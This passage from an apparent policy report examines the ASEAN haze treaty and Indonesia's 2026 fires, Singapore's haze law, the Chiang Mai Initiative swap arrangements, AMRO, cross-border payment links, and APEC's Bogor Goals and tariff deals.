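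Less land burned in the 2025 season than in 2019, which until 2026 was the record year in the data of Nusantara Atlas, a group that monitors deforestation by satellite. Then a strong El Niño returned. Nusantara Atlas counted about 896,000 hectares burned in 2026 as of August and 1.92 million by the end of September, according to AsiaOne's *Indonesia's burned land doubles in September as fires rage, data shows* (2026). The Straits Times' *Indonesia fires burned through nearly 2.9 million ha* (2026) reports that the total had reached 2.88 million hectares by the end of October, a figure the group's founder considers conservative because smoke hid some of the burned land.

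Indonesia's health ministry recorded more than 50,000 respiratory infections linked to the fires in July and August, and at least 5.5 million people in Borneo and Sumatra had breathed the smoke by early September. By November the fires had sickened hundreds of thousands. Malaysia closed schools in several states in October, as The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN to discuss tackling transboundary haze ahead of November summit* (2026) reported. On October 14 Singapore's hourly reading of fine particles was the highest since 2015, according to CNA's *Singapore keeping options open on haze prosecution against companies* (2026). Experts estimated that the haze cost Singapore S$2.32 billion for the year, 4 percent more than in 2015.

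Indonesia was legally bound to prevent the enormous fire damage of both 2015 and 2026. Eleven years of full membership did not stop a disaster on the scale of 2015 from happening again, although the areas burned are not strictly comparable because the satellite images differ. The recurrence is strong evidence that the treaty does not achieve its purpose in a severe drought. It is weaker evidence about how much the treaty helps, which depends on how bad the fires would have been without it.

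### A statistical estimate that is too large

A 2026 preprint, *The Effectiveness of the ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution*, tries to measure that difference. It divides the region into 41,932 local communities and measures haze by satellite, from how much light airborne particles block. It combines two methods. The first compares changes in haze where a state had ratified with changes elsewhere over the same period, which is possible because states ratified on different dates. The second looks for a sudden shift in haze at ratification. The model adjusts for wind, rain, temperature, drought, forest cover, burned area, income and several other factors.

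The preprint finds that haze fell by 2.885 standard deviations, based on about 2.5 million observations from the two years on either side of each ratification. A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average. The estimate changes little with the period chosen, ranging from 2.8 to 3.3 for windows between three months and ten years. The estimated fall is larger in coastal communities than inland.

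Taken literally, the estimate is not credible. One standard deviation of haze is 117.77 on the preprint's scale, so the fall would be

2.885 × 117.77 ≈ 340

while the average haze level in the data is only 248. Ratification would have removed more haze than the average community had. The preprint describes all its coefficients as standardized, and if this includes the variable for ratification, whose own standard deviation is 0.5, the implied fall is twice as large again.

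A more serious doubt comes from a check in the preprint that repeats the analysis using only data from before ratification, when the treaty could not yet have had its supposed effect. The coefficient should then be close to zero, but it is −2.953, almost the same as the main result. The preprint instead tests the gap in trends between the groups, which is small (−0.015) and not statistically significant, so haze does seem to have been moving in parallel before states joined. But the large coefficient suggests that the main estimate reflects a lasting difference between places or periods that existed before ratification. Such a difference would also explain why the result hardly changes with the length of the window.

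A placebo test counts in the preprint's favor. When ratification is falsely dated to 2006, the coefficient is 0.970 with a one-year window and −0.007 with a two-year window, neither statistically significant, so the method does not produce a large fall at every date. However, 2006 is an unfortunate choice because Cambodia did ratify that year, and the placebo result does not explain the coefficient of −2.953.

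It is also unclear how the treaty could have produced such a fall. Six states ratified it between December 2002 and September 2003, more than a decade before Indonesia did. Singapore's ratification could not stop fires in Sumatra, so if Singapore's air improved sharply in 2003, something else was probably responsible. The treaty would most plausibly reduce haze by reducing fires, but the model holds burned area constant, so it would miss much of that effect. The satellite measurements also include particles from other sources, such as traffic and industry. The preprint gives little reason to believe in a large effect, although it does not rule out a small one.

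### Rain, domestic policy and outside money

Haze varies so much with the weather that comparing only a few years can support opposite conclusions about the treaty. El Niño droughts accompanied the fires of 1997, 2015 and 2026. Comparing 2015 with the wetter years just after it would suggest a dramatic improvement in the treaty's first years with Indonesia as a member, while comparing 2014 with 2026 would suggest that haze had become much worse. Decades of deforestation and drainage have also contributed to the fires by leaving more land ready to burn in a dry year.

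Indonesia also changed its own policies after 2015. In 2016, President Joko Widodo created an agency to restore peatlands, and the government tightened its rules on draining and clearing them. Because these steps came soon after ratification, their effects are hard to separate from the treaty's. Domestic politics can also make haze worse. The June 2026 forecast listed Indonesian budget cuts and demand for biofuel, much of which comes from palm oil, among the reasons to expect severe haze, and the treaty contains no rule that would have stopped either.

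Foreign donors may also have contributed to any improvement. Charusombat (2025), in *Enhancing Transboundary Haze Pollution Cooperation in Southeast Asia (2003-2020)*, studies outside support for ASEAN's work on haze. The International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, runs one such support program with ASEAN. The treaty may have helped attract this money by giving donors a plan to fund and officials to work with.

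Qualitative research provides more evidence about institutions than about smoke. *ASEAN's Adaptive Institutional Responses to Transboundary Haze Pollution* (Ryu and Lee, 2026) traces cooperation since the 1995 plan and finds that it progressed from a low to a medium level of institutionalization. This progress is compatible with the fires of 2026. Members have more committees, strategies and shared data than they had in 1997, but Indonesia's national and local authorities and landholders still make the decisions that determine how much land burns.

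ASEAN's haze rules went from a voluntary plan to a binding treaty in seven years, but the results did not match those on ozone. The haze rules became legally binding, but little else changed. The ozone treaties also gained precise limits, funding and trade restrictions, and CFCs had cheap substitutes.

### Singapore's law against foreign polluters

Singapore created its own enforcement tool. Its parliament passed the Transboundary Haze Pollution Act on August 5, 2014, some weeks before Indonesia's parliament approved the treaty. The law applies to companies that cause or condone fires abroad if the smoke pollutes Singapore. Because it targets companies rather than governments, Singapore did not need the consent of any other ASEAN member.

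Hamzah and Begum (2026), in *Errant firms face $20m fine, blocked financial services under proposed changes*, explain how the original law worked. The authorities could act once air quality had stayed in the unhealthy range for 24 hours in any part of Singapore. They then served legal notices on suspected firms and asked for information. A guilty firm faced a fine of up to S$100,000 a day, capped at S$2 million. A firm could avoid liability if a natural disaster or war was the sole cause, if someone had acted without its knowledge, or if it had taken reasonable steps to prevent and fight the fires.

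Singapore has used the law in two haze seasons, 2015 and 2026, but has not fined anyone. In 2026 it sent notices to ten Singapore-based firms and ten Indonesian ones, according to CNA's *Singapore looking to strengthen haze law, may make amendments* (2026). It had not prosecuted any company by the end of that October.

Evidence is the main obstacle. Investigators depended largely on what the firms chose to tell them, and the burned land lay in another country. They also had to deliver documents physically, which was difficult when a firm had no office in Singapore. Proving who lit a fire in Kalimantan, and that its smoke reached Singapore, is much harder than enforcing the oil tanker rules, for which ports only had to check a certificate on a ship already in the harbor.

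Parliament amended the law on November 4, 2026. The amendment raised the maximum fine to S$20 million and allowed the authorities to act before smoke arrives (Ong, 2026, *Singapore passes tougher haze law, raises maximum fine to S$20 million*). The authorities can now serve documents by email, restrict business dealings with suspected offenders, hold trials in a defendant's absence and make suspected firms appoint outside assessors.

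The higher fine is still small compared with the damage. If all twenty firms that received notices in 2026 paid the new maximum, the total would be S$400 million, about 17 percent of the year's estimated cost to Singapore. Under the old limit, it would have been less than 2 percent. The restrictions on business may matter more, since plantation groups depend on banks and trading partners, many of them in Singapore. But they will affect only firms that depend on Singapore, not small landholders who sell locally.

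The law may have deterred some burning even without a conviction, though the 2026 fires suggest that any effect was modest. Its sponsors never promised much. The minister who introduced it in 2014 called it "not a silver bullet", according to Eco-Business' *Parliament passes transboundary haze pollution bill*. Grace Fu, the minister responsible for the 2026 amendment, described it in the same words.

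### Disagreement over the remedy

The 2026 fires put haze back on the agenda of ASEAN's leaders. AsiaOne's *Malaysia calls for science‑based co-operation and long‑term ASEAN funding* (2026) describes Malaysia's proposal for joint scientific work and a long-term haze fund. A fund could help where local authorities lack equipment or villagers need another way to clear land. It would do less about companies that can afford to stop burning but choose not to.

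Ong and Mahmood (2026) argue in *ASEAN has the tools to tackle the haze crisis* that ASEAN does not need a new treaty. Experts in CNA's *Malaysia wants ASEAN to rethink its haze pact* (2026) think the 2030 goal will be hard to reach without stronger enforcement and accountability. Both views can be right, because the existing treaty already obliges Indonesia to prevent and control fires and would help if it were better used, but nothing in it makes that more likely than before.

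Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027 and plans to work on strengthening the agreement, according to Eco-Business's *Singapore to ratify long-delayed Asean haze centre agreement ahead of 2027 chairmanship*. The chair can put numerical limits or outside inspections on the agenda, but these measures would bind Indonesia only if Indonesia accepted them.

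## Regional financial cooperation: the Chiang Mai swap lines and linked payments

ASEAN's members have made much more exact promises on finance than on haze. Since 2000 they have agreed with China, Japan and South Korea to lend one another foreign currency in an emergency, and the current agreement sets how much each state must provide, how much it may borrow and how many votes it has. As of May 2026 no state had borrowed under it. Central banks in the region have also linked their payment systems two at a time, and people used these links nearly 38 million times in 2025.

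### The 1997 crisis and the first swap lines

In July 1997 Thailand's central bank, which had spent most of its usable dollars defending the baht, let the currency fall. Investors then pulled money out of other Asian countries, and Indonesia and South Korea also ran short of the dollars they needed to repay foreign debts. All three borrowed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run out of foreign currency. In return, the IMF required high interest rates, tight budgets and the closure of weak banks, and many people in the region blamed these conditions for deepening the recession.

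Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund during the crisis so that the region could lend to its own members. The IMF and the US Treasury quickly defeated the idea, according to RSIS (2011), a research school in Singapore.

In May 2000 the finance ministers of ASEAN+3 met in Chiang Mai, Thailand, and settled for a smaller arrangement, the Chiang Mai Initiative, which they presented as a supplement to existing international lending. It enlarged the ASEAN Swap Arrangement, a small facility dating from 1977, to $1 billion and added new swap lines between pairs of countries. In a currency swap, the borrower's central bank exchanges its own currency for dollars, then later reverses the exchange and pays interest.

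The network grew from six swap lines worth $17 billion in 2002 to 16 worth $80 billion in 2007, according to the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the region's economies. Only eight countries had lines, and a country in trouble had to approach each lender separately. The New Bagehot Project's *Association of Southeast Asian Nations + 3*, a Yale case study, notes that members kept building up their own foreign currency reserves and concludes that they had little confidence in the lines.

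### Why South Korea and Singapore turned to the Federal Reserve

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, banks around the world rushed to get dollars. Siregar and Miyaki note that even countries with large reserves could suddenly run short. No member used its Chiang Mai lines. In October the US Federal Reserve opened swap lines of $30 billion each for South Korea and Singapore. South Korea borrowed under its line, but Singapore never needed to.

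In 2012 East Asia Forum's *Monetary integration in ASEAN+3* was still urging AMRO to find out why countries such as South Korea had preferred to borrow from the Federal Reserve rather than through the Chiang Mai lines. The loan terms suggest an answer. The Federal Reserve creates dollars, so it can lend them without drawing on reserves, whereas Japan or China would have been lending dollars they might soon need. South Korea could also get the whole amount from one lender. Most of the Chiang Mai money was available only to countries with an IMF program, which South Korea had strong political reasons to avoid after 1997, while the Federal Reserve did not require one.

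Supplying dollars in a global panic is close to a single-best-effort problem, because one institution can do it alone. But that institution chooses whom to help. Singapore was the only ASEAN member to get a Federal Reserve swap line in 2008 and again in 2020, when the pandemic caused another dollar shortage. The others had to rely on their own reserves, their neighbors or the IMF.

### One contract in place of many

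In 2009 the ASEAN+3 ministers agreed to replace the separate swap lines with a single contract, the Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralisation (CMIM). It took effect on March 24, 2010, with $120 billion in pledges from the thirteen states and Hong Kong. News reports, especially in Asia, widely treated it as the start of an Asian Monetary Fund (Dixon 2012, *The contradictions of the Asian Monetary Fund*). In July 2014 the members doubled the pledges to $240 billion and added a precautionary line, which lets a member with sound policies arrange credit before a crisis.

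Each central bank in the CMIM keeps control of the money it has pledged, rather than paying it into a common fund, and transfers it only when a member borrows. A member can decline to contribute to a particular loan if the other members' officials approve. In exceptional circumstances, including domestic legal limits, it can decline without their approval. The contract has never been published, and it may not have the force of law in every member country.

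The CMIM is much more precise than the haze treaty but less binding in one respect, because it gives members a way to avoid paying.

### Contributions, loans and votes

The members differ enormously in wealth, and the contract's terms explicitly account for this. Each member can borrow up to its pledge multiplied by a fixed "purchasing multiple", which is higher for smaller contributors. Most members can borrow 40 percent of their maximum without an IMF program. The table uses the figures in AMRO's *Members and Voting Power* (2025).

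| Member | Pledge ($ billion) | Multiple | Maximum loan ($ billion) | Available without an IMF program ($ billion) | Share of votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 76.8 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 15.36 | 28.41 |
| China, excluding Hong Kong | 68.4 | 0.5 | 34.2 | 13.68 | 25.43 |
| South Korea | 38.4 | 1 | 38.4 | 15.36 | 14.77 |
| Hong Kong | 8.4 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 2.98 |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand (each) | 9.104 | 2.5 | 22.76 | 9.104 | 4.37 |
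| Vietnam | 2.0 | 5 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 1.85 |
| Cambodia | 0.24 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 1.22 |
| Myanmar | 0.12 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1.18 |
| Brunei and Laos (each) | 0.06 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.16 |

Indonesia's numbers show how the formula works:

maximum loan = 9.104 × 2.5 = $22.76 billion

available without the IMF = 22.76 × 0.4 = $9.104 billion

The second figure equals Indonesia's own pledge because 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. Without an IMF program, Laos can borrow twice its pledge, and Japan only a fifth of its own. Hong Kong isn't a member of the IMF, so it can use only the part that requires no IMF program.

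China, Japan and South Korea pledge 80 percent of the money, and the ten ASEAN members in the table pledge the other $48 billion. But those ten can borrow up to $126.2 billion in total, more than two and a half times what they pledge. In effect, the richer states are offering a side payment in the form of insurance on favorable terms. Borrowers still pay interest at 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark dollar rate, and the margin can rise to 3 points if they keep renewing the loan.

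Status mattered as well as money in setting the members' shares. China and Hong Kong together pledge exactly as much as Japan, and MacroScan's *ASEAN Financial Safety* explains this as a way to balance the influence of two rivals. Timor-Leste joined ASEAN after the shares were settled and is not yet in the table. In May 2026 the ASEAN+3 ministers asked their deputies to help Timor-Leste understand how the CMIM and AMRO work.

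Under the contract, ministers and central bank governors decide by consensus on basic matters, such as the size of the pool and each member's contribution. Their deputies approve individual loans, renewals and findings of default by a two-thirds majority of weighted votes. Each state gets 3.2 basic votes plus one vote for every billion dollars it pledges. Hong Kong gets no basic votes. Laos therefore has about 1.2 percent of the votes, although it supplies 0.025 percent of the money.

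The members have 281.6 votes in total, and a loan needs two-thirds of them, or about 188. The ten ASEAN members together have 80 votes, Japan 80, China with Hong Kong 80, and South Korea 41.6. If everyone votes, any three of these four groups can approve a loan and none can block one alone. China, Japan and South Korea can therefore outvote all of ASEAN. China cannot stop a loan to a country it is in a dispute with unless it has support from other members.

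This mix of consensus and majority voting suits a pool of money, and perhaps also a shared pool of computing power or AI testing staff. Consensus stops a member's pledge from being raised against its will, and majority voting stops a single member from holding up an urgent loan. But a vote to lend doesn't guarantee the money, because members kept some control of their reserves and a lender can still invoke its right not to contribute.

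### The IMF's role in a regional scheme

A country that wants to borrow more than 40 percent of its maximum from the CMIM must have an IMF program. The arrangement grew out of resentment of the IMF, but its lenders have good reason to want this rule. They need some assurance of repayment, and it would be awkward for Japan or China to tell Indonesia to cut its budget, especially in a region where governments avoid interfering in one another's affairs. The IMF can make such demands for them. AMRO (2026) calls the 40 percent threshold a de facto safeguard, particularly in the early years, when the CMIM had no framework for setting its own loan conditions.

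The share available without an IMF program started at 20 percent in 2010 and rose to 30 percent in 2014 and 40 percent in March 2021. Malaysia's central bank said the latest increase made the money "more readily available to the countries in need", Malay Mail (2021) reported. Indonesia's 2010 pledge of $4.77 billion, listed in the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *CMIM Contributions and Purchasing Multiples*, allowed it to borrow about $2.4 billion without an IMF program, roughly a quarter of what it can borrow that way today.

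The amount is still modest for a serious crisis. Thailand's international rescue package in 1997 was about $17 billion, nearly twice what it could borrow from the CMIM today without the IMF, even before adjusting for inflation or the growth of Thailand's economy.

### Sixteen years without a loan

AMRO's policy paper confirms that no member had drawn on the CMIM since its launch in 2010, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. No member had used the bilateral lines that preceded it either. AMRO attributes this partly to the region's economic resilience and partly to the availability of other funding.

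An emergency facility can work without being used. If investors know that a country can borrow dollars, they have less reason to flee, and the country may never need the loan. Singapore's unused Federal Reserve line may have helped in this way in 2008. AMRO also points out that two other regional lenders, the euro area's rescue fund and the Latin American Reserve Fund, each opened a special pandemic credit line in 2020 that nobody used.

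But both of those institutions had made loans in earlier crises, so borrowers and investors knew they could lend. The CMIM has no such record. Deterrence also doesn't explain why members that needed dollars got them elsewhere. In 2020 the central banks of Japan, South Korea and Singapore all borrowed from the Federal Reserve. Myanmar, which had no Federal Reserve line, took an emergency loan of more than $350 million from the IMF that June. Without an IMF program, it could have borrowed at most $180 million from the CMIM, which was then 30 percent of its $600 million maximum.

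According to the New Bagehot Project, the explanations AMRO researchers offered in 2018 included the stigma of the IMF link and uncertainty about whether the system was ready to operate and whether lending central banks would approve a request. In 2014, the economists Jayant Menon and Hal Hill called the CMIM "unusable" because it consisted of promises and lacked procedures for a fast-moving emergency. A 2020 article co-written by a former Indonesian finance minister described the approval process as slow and politically complex.

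In a 2022 speech, Rhee Chang-yong, then governor of the Bank of Korea, pointed out a deeper weakness in the CMIM, which is that it depends on members trusting one another to hand over reserves during a crisis. If only one country is in trouble, the others can easily afford to help. When a shock hits the whole region, every lender has reason to keep its dollars, so the promises are least reliable when several members need them.

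The CMIM may still have deterred some panics, though this would be hard to detect because nobody can observe panics that did not happen. But it has probably mattered much less as a source of emergency money than its $240 billion size suggests. Its members act as if they share this view, keeping large reserves of their own and repeatedly rewriting the contract to make borrowing easier. By April 2026 the ASEAN central banks had also re-established the older ASEAN Swap Arrangement, as ASEAN (2026) announced.

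### AMRO, the monitoring office

Lenders want to know a borrower's condition before they lend their reserves. In 2009 the ASEAN+3 ministers agreed to create an independent office to monitor members' economies, and the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO) opened in Singapore in April 2011. It began as a company under Singapore law so that it could start work quickly. Members then signed a treaty, the *Agreement Establishing ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office* (2016), which made it an international organization. Members set up AMRO much faster than ASEAN's haze center, probably in part because they might have to lend billions to a neighbor.

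AMRO's staff visit member countries every year, assess their economies and look for risks that could spread across borders. They also train officials, with funding from China, Japan and South Korea. If a member asked for a loan, AMRO would analyze its finances and recommend terms, but the members' deputies would decide. Since 2013, AMRO has helped members rehearse loan requests, sometimes with the IMF. The rehearsal planned for late 2026 was to include actual transfers of money.

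An office that could judge borrowers and design loan conditions might let members rely less on the IMF. Boston University's *Institutionalizing Financial Cooperation in East Asia*, which summarizes a 2020 article by William Grimes and William Kring, describes the CMIM as functionally subordinate to the IMF and calls AMRO's independence a prerequisite for changing that. But AMRO has not yet designed conditions for a real loan, and its policy paper lists this among the skills it needs to strengthen. AMRO is also moving closer to the IMF in some respects. Thailand Business News' *AMRO and IMF Renew Agreement to Support Regional Stability and Capacity Building* (2026) reported that the two extended their cooperation agreement in October 2026 through 2029.

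Governments tolerate AMRO's scrutiny partly because it is advisory. They are less willing to give the IMF routine access, and its staff can attend ASEAN+3 finance meetings only if the members approve each time.

### Faster loans and money paid in advance

Recent reforms address two of the critics' complaints, that the CMIM is slow and that its money is uncertain. The first reform created a Rapid Financing Facility for urgent needs after a sudden outside shock, such as a pandemic or natural disaster. Ministers discussed the idea in 2023, endorsed it in 2024 and approved the legal text in May 2025. It took effect on November 11, 2026, a week after the last of the thirteen states completed the signing procedures (The Korea Herald, *Revised regional currency swap arrangement takes effect*, 2026). The same amendment lets members renew drawings under the precautionary line (EconoTimes, *Asia's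 CMIM Adds Rapid Financing Facility for Sudden External Shocks*, 2026).

Members thus needed more than three years to agree on a way to lend quickly. Loans need only a two-thirds vote, but every member must agree to changes to the contract and then sign them. The reform eventually passed without a veto, but a pandemic could have struck before the last member signed.

The second reform, which members are considering, would go further by introducing paid-in capital. Members would transfer some money in advance to a common legal entity. This would at least partly answer Rhee's objection, since a lender can't withhold money it has already handed over. It would also turn part of the CMIM from a set of promises into something much closer to the Asian Monetary Fund that Japan proposed in 1997.

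One difficulty is that a country that pays billions into a common pool may look weaker if it can no longer count the money among the reserves its central bank holds to reassure investors. Asia Business Daily's *Specific Model Outlined for Recognizing Paid-In Capital as Foreign Exchange Reserves* reports that the central banks of South Korea and Malaysia led the technical work on this problem. By May 2026 members had made considerable progress on it with IMF staff, according to ASEAN+3 (2026).

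Agreeing on who controls the money is proving harder. The ministers had agreed on three of four principles for the new entity, but not on governance, and they adopted a roadmap with a flexible timeline. States will accept majority votes over promised money more easily than over money they have already paid, because they can still refuse to pay what they promised, so stronger commitments make the voting rules more contentious. Because the change is a basic matter, any member can hold it up.

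### Payment links, two countries at a time

A traditional international transfer often passes through several banks, each of which may charge a fee and check the details, and it can take one to three working days. Many countries have domestic systems that move money between bank accounts in seconds. If two countries connect their systems, people can send money across the border almost as quickly.

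The first real-time link of this kind, made in 2021, joined Thailand's PromptPay to Singapore's PayNow. According to AMRO, it cut transfer times from days to seconds and greatly reduced costs. Other links use QR codes, so a Thai tourist in Indonesia can scan a shop's code with a Thai banking app and pay in baht while the shop receives rupiah. Similar links now include Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia and Vietnam, so poorer ASEAN members have been able to take part.

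Central banks built most of these links in pairs. Indonesia and Thailand, for example, launched a QR payment service in September 2022. Two months later, the central banks of Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand signed an agreement to cooperate more broadly on payments, BizASEAN reported. They did not need to wait for the rest of ASEAN or sign a treaty with penalties.

The number of links had reached 29 by December 2025, including some with countries outside ASEAN. In 2025 people used them to make 36.2 million QR payments worth $716.4 million, or about $20 each on average, and 1.6 million person-to-person transfers worth $305.7 million, or about $190 each on average. The Star's *Asean cross-border QR payment surges to RM12.9mil transactions in 1H25* (2025) reports 12.9 million QR transactions for the first half of the year. If the two counts are comparable, people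 made about 80 percent more QR payments in the second half than in the first. By August 2026 there were 30 QR links and four person-to-person links.

Total cross-border QR payments are still tiny, at less than $5 for each of the 147 million visitors ASEAN countries received in 2025. Yet AMRO's *ASEAN+3 has made strong progress on cross-border payment connectivity* calls the region a global leader in cross-border retail payments. That lead partly reflects how slow payments are elsewhere. The Group of 20 aims for 75 percent of cross-border payments to arrive within an hour by the end of 2027, but in 2025 only 35.4 percent of retail payment services worldwide met the one-hour standard (Pongsaparn, Pande and colleagues, 2026, *ASEAN+3 cross-border payments, regional connectivity, and way forward*).

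The links have succeeded mainly because they resemble a common standard. Both countries gain whenever someone uses a link, neither has to give up scarce reserves, and a central bank that broke the technical rules would mostly cut off its own customers. A swap line, by contrast, requires one country to take a risk for another's benefit, possibly during a panic. These incentives explain more of the difference in use between the two arrangements than the skill of their designers does.

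Linking countries in pairs becomes cumbersome as more join. Connecting all eleven ASEAN members directly would take 55 links (11 × 10 ÷ 2), while a common hub, which Project Nexus aims to build, would need only eleven. Members of a hub must agree on more than two linked countries do, including technical formats, checks for money laundering and responsibility for fraud. Pongsaparn and colleagues identify three continuing obstacles: differences in regulation, differences in technology and the difficulty of expanding the present links. They also want better connections for large payments between banks, which matter more for trade and investment than tourists' purchases do.

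ASEAN's 2026 digital agreement covers payments too, but the wider ASEAN+3 group is still discussing them. In November 2026 its finance and central bank deputies agreed in Kyoto to set up a working group on payment links and the regulation of digital assets. According to EconoTimes' *ASEAN+3 Establishes Working Group for Digital-Asset and Cross-Border-Payment Talks* (2026), they announced no common licensing standards or single payment system.

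## APEC trade targets: the Bogor Goals, sector deals and the environmental goods list

A payment link benefits both countries and threatens few people in either. Cutting tariffs (taxes on imports) also tends to benefit both countries, but the producers it exposes to foreign competition usually object. APEC has nevertheless tried to lower tariffs through voluntary promises since 1994, and average tariffs in the region have since fallen by more than half. Governments were also cutting tariffs under WTO rules and for their own reasons, so the fall alone does not show that APEC's promises made a difference.

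### The Bogor Goals

In November 1994 APEC's leaders met in Bogor, Indonesia, and promised "free and open trade and investment" across the region. The industrialized members (Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United States) were to do so by 2010 and the developing members by 2020. South Korea and Singapore counted as developing.

The leaders set exact dates for free and open trade but did not define it. Keating (1994), in *Statement by the Prime Minister, the Hon P J Keating MP*, took it to mean removing tariffs and other trade barriers. When the last deadline arrived, APEC's own analysts, Kuriyama, Sangaraju and colleagues (2020), wrote in *Final Review of APEC's Progress Towards the Bogor Goals* that the goals called for further reducing barriers and were "not about a full elimination". Under Keating's definition, every member that still had a tariff missed the target, but under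 this weaker one almost any cut counted as progress.

Inter Press Service (1998) reported that Japan, as APEC's host in 1995, secured an agreement that all trade opening would be flexible, voluntary and non-binding. APEC called its method "concerted unilateral liberalization" (APEC, 1998). Each government chose its own cuts and published them in its Individual Action Plan, in the hope that governments would do more if they saw others acting. Members also drew up collective plans in 15 areas of trade and investment.

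At the first deadline, in 2010, APEC assessed the five industrialized members and eight developing members that had volunteered (APEC, 2010). It praised their progress but concluded that they still had "some way to go". No member faced any consequence, and in 2011 APEC agreed to hold further peer reviews every two years. These reviews identified backsliding, such as a growing use of trade restrictions other than tariffs, but each government could decide whether to act on the findings.

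### How far tariffs fell, and why

| Measure, APEC members | 1994 | Most recent figure in the 2020 review |
|---|---|---|
| Average tariff | 13.9% | 5.2% (2019) |
| Share of product types with no tariff | 24.9% | 48.5% (2019) |
| Average share of imports with no tariff | 25.7% | 61.6% (2018) |
| Trade agreements in force | 21 | 177 (2019) |
| Trade agreements between APEC members | 5 | 66 (2019) |

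In 2019 the industrialized members still had an average tariff of 3.2 percent, nine years after their deadline. Tariffs on farm goods averaged 11.6 percent across APEC, and some members had raised theirs since 1994.

The tariffs in the table are the standard rates that a country charges all WTO members. Many traders paid less than this under bilateral or regional trade agreements. The share of members' trade with partners in such agreements rose from less than a third in 1994 to nearly two-thirds by 2018. In 2010 a Japanese official argued that these agreements should count as progress toward APEC's goals (The Japan Times, 2010). Unlike APEC, however, the agreements bind each side to cut tariffs in return for the other's cuts.

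APEC's influence on the standard rates is harder to separate from the WTO's. WTO members promise not to charge more than a maximum rate for each product. If a country charges close to its maximum, the WTO limit is probably holding its tariffs down, but if it charges far less, something else must be responsible. *Implementation of APEC Environmental Goods List Commitments* (Vijil, 2014) compared the maximum rates with the rates countries actually charged in 2011 for the 54 products that APEC later chose as environmental goods.

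| Member | Average WTO maximum (%) | Average standard tariff (%) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5.07 | 4.99 |
| South Korea | 7.56 | 5.41 |
| Chile | 25.00 | 6.00 |
| Indonesia | 25.08 | 2.87 |
| Peru | 30.00 | 0.25 |
| Mexico | 35.04 | 5.16 |

China's tariffs were almost exactly at the limit it had accepted when it joined the WTO in 2001, so WTO membership probably explains them. The WTO did not require Indonesia, Peru or Mexico to go nearly as low as they did. These governments may have wanted cheaper imports for their own industries, and APEC may have encouraged them. Chile charges the same 6 percent on almost everything it imports, which looks like a domestic decision about the whole tariff system rather than a response to APEC.

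Trade flows do not show whether the Bogor Goals made a difference. Members' total trade in goods grew from $4.1 trillion in 1994 to $19.0 trillion in 2019, but the share they traded with one another fell from 71.9 to 67.4 percent. That fall does not count against APEC, because members gave their lower standard tariffs to outsiders too. The Goals may have helped reformers win arguments at home, but the tariff record looks much as it would if governments had reported what they were already doing.

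### Why the sector plan collapsed

APEC next tried to get faster results by opening whole industries together. In 1997 it chose 15 sectors for early tariff cuts and planned to settle nine of them the following year. The nine covered $1.5 trillion of global trade, according to SUNS (1998), a trade news bulletin. Sixteen of APEC's 18 members at the time took part.

The sectors formed a package so that each government could set gains for its exporters against losses for its protected industries. As with any tariff deal, each government would do best if the others opened their markets while it kept its own protected, so letting members drop their sensitive sectors could cause the whole package to fail. In ABAC's 1998 Recommendations and APEC Actions, APEC's business advisers therefore wanted to let governments phase in their cuts but not opt out of sectors.

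Japan had joined the agreement to open the nine sectors early, but fish and forest products were sensitive because both industries were politically powerful and feared foreign competition. The Japan Times (1998) reported in February that a draft called for ending tariffs on fish by 2005 and other barriers by 2007. By November, every other participant had agreed to go ahead in both sectors, according to a US official quoted by the newspaper.

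Japan blamed its recession and rising unemployment. This can't be the whole explanation, since South Korea was in a deeper recession and offered to open its own fish and forest markets. Charlene Barshefsky, the US Trade Representative, rejected the idea that Japan could make token cuts in the two sectors (*Transcript* of a November 13 briefing). But developing members led by Malaysia insisted, correctly under APEC's rules, that the plan was voluntary and that nobody should press a member to make commitments (SUNS, 1998).

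The other members could have gone ahead without Japan, but Japan was the world's second-largest economy, and access to its markets was a large part of what they hoped to gain. If they had cut their standard tariffs without Japan, Japanese exporters would have benefited while Japan opened nothing in return. Ministers instead sent the tariff cuts to the WTO. Barshefsky hoped that Japan would do there in 1999 "what it was incapable of doing in the APEC context alone", according to the *Transcript* (1998) of a second briefing. The WTO's Seattle conference collapsed that December, and the package went no further.

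### How information technology succeeded

APEC had done better with information technology two years earlier. Its leaders backed a proposal to end tariffs on products such as computers, semiconductors and telecommunications equipment, and in December 1996 a group of WTO members adopted it as the Information Technology Agreement. Kuriyama and colleagues credit APEC with leading the effort. But the United States, Canada, Japan and the European Union were already working on a deal, so APEC may have sped it up and widened support for it without being essential.

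The agreement would take effect only once its participants accounted for about 90 percent of world trade in the products. This gave a government some protection against opening its market while major competitors kept theirs closed. Countries outside the agreement would also get the lower tariffs, but with 90 percent coverage they would account for too little of the trade to matter much. APEC could not have reached that level alone, because the European Union is not a member.

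Participants wrote the cuts into their WTO commitments, which made the cuts enforceable. The United States, Japan and Taiwan later complained that the European Union was charging duties on products the agreement covered, including some flat-panel displays. A WTO panel ruled in their favor in 2010. APEC has no comparable way to settle disputes.

The products also made agreement easier. Many Asian economies exported electronics and built them from imported parts, so a tariff on chips raised costs for their own manufacturers. Fish and timber producers had no such reason to want cheaper imports. Because the agreement covered only one industry, no government had to open a protected sector to imports to join it.

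APEC also helped expand the list of products in 2015. In March 2025 its trade officials were discussing a Japanese study proposing ways to expand it again, according to APEC's *Annex B* (2025).

### The environmental goods list

In 2011 APEC's leaders promised to cut tariffs on environmental goods to 5 percent or less by the end of 2015, before they had agreed which goods would count. Just before the September 2012 summit, negotiators settled on 54 product categories, including solar panels, wind turbines, pollution-monitoring equipment and bamboo flooring. Malaysia's trade minister said APEC had agreed on a list in less than a year, while a similar proposal at the WTO had produced nothing in ten years, Eco-Business reported. The leaders' text, published by TASS, allowed for members' "economic circumstances".

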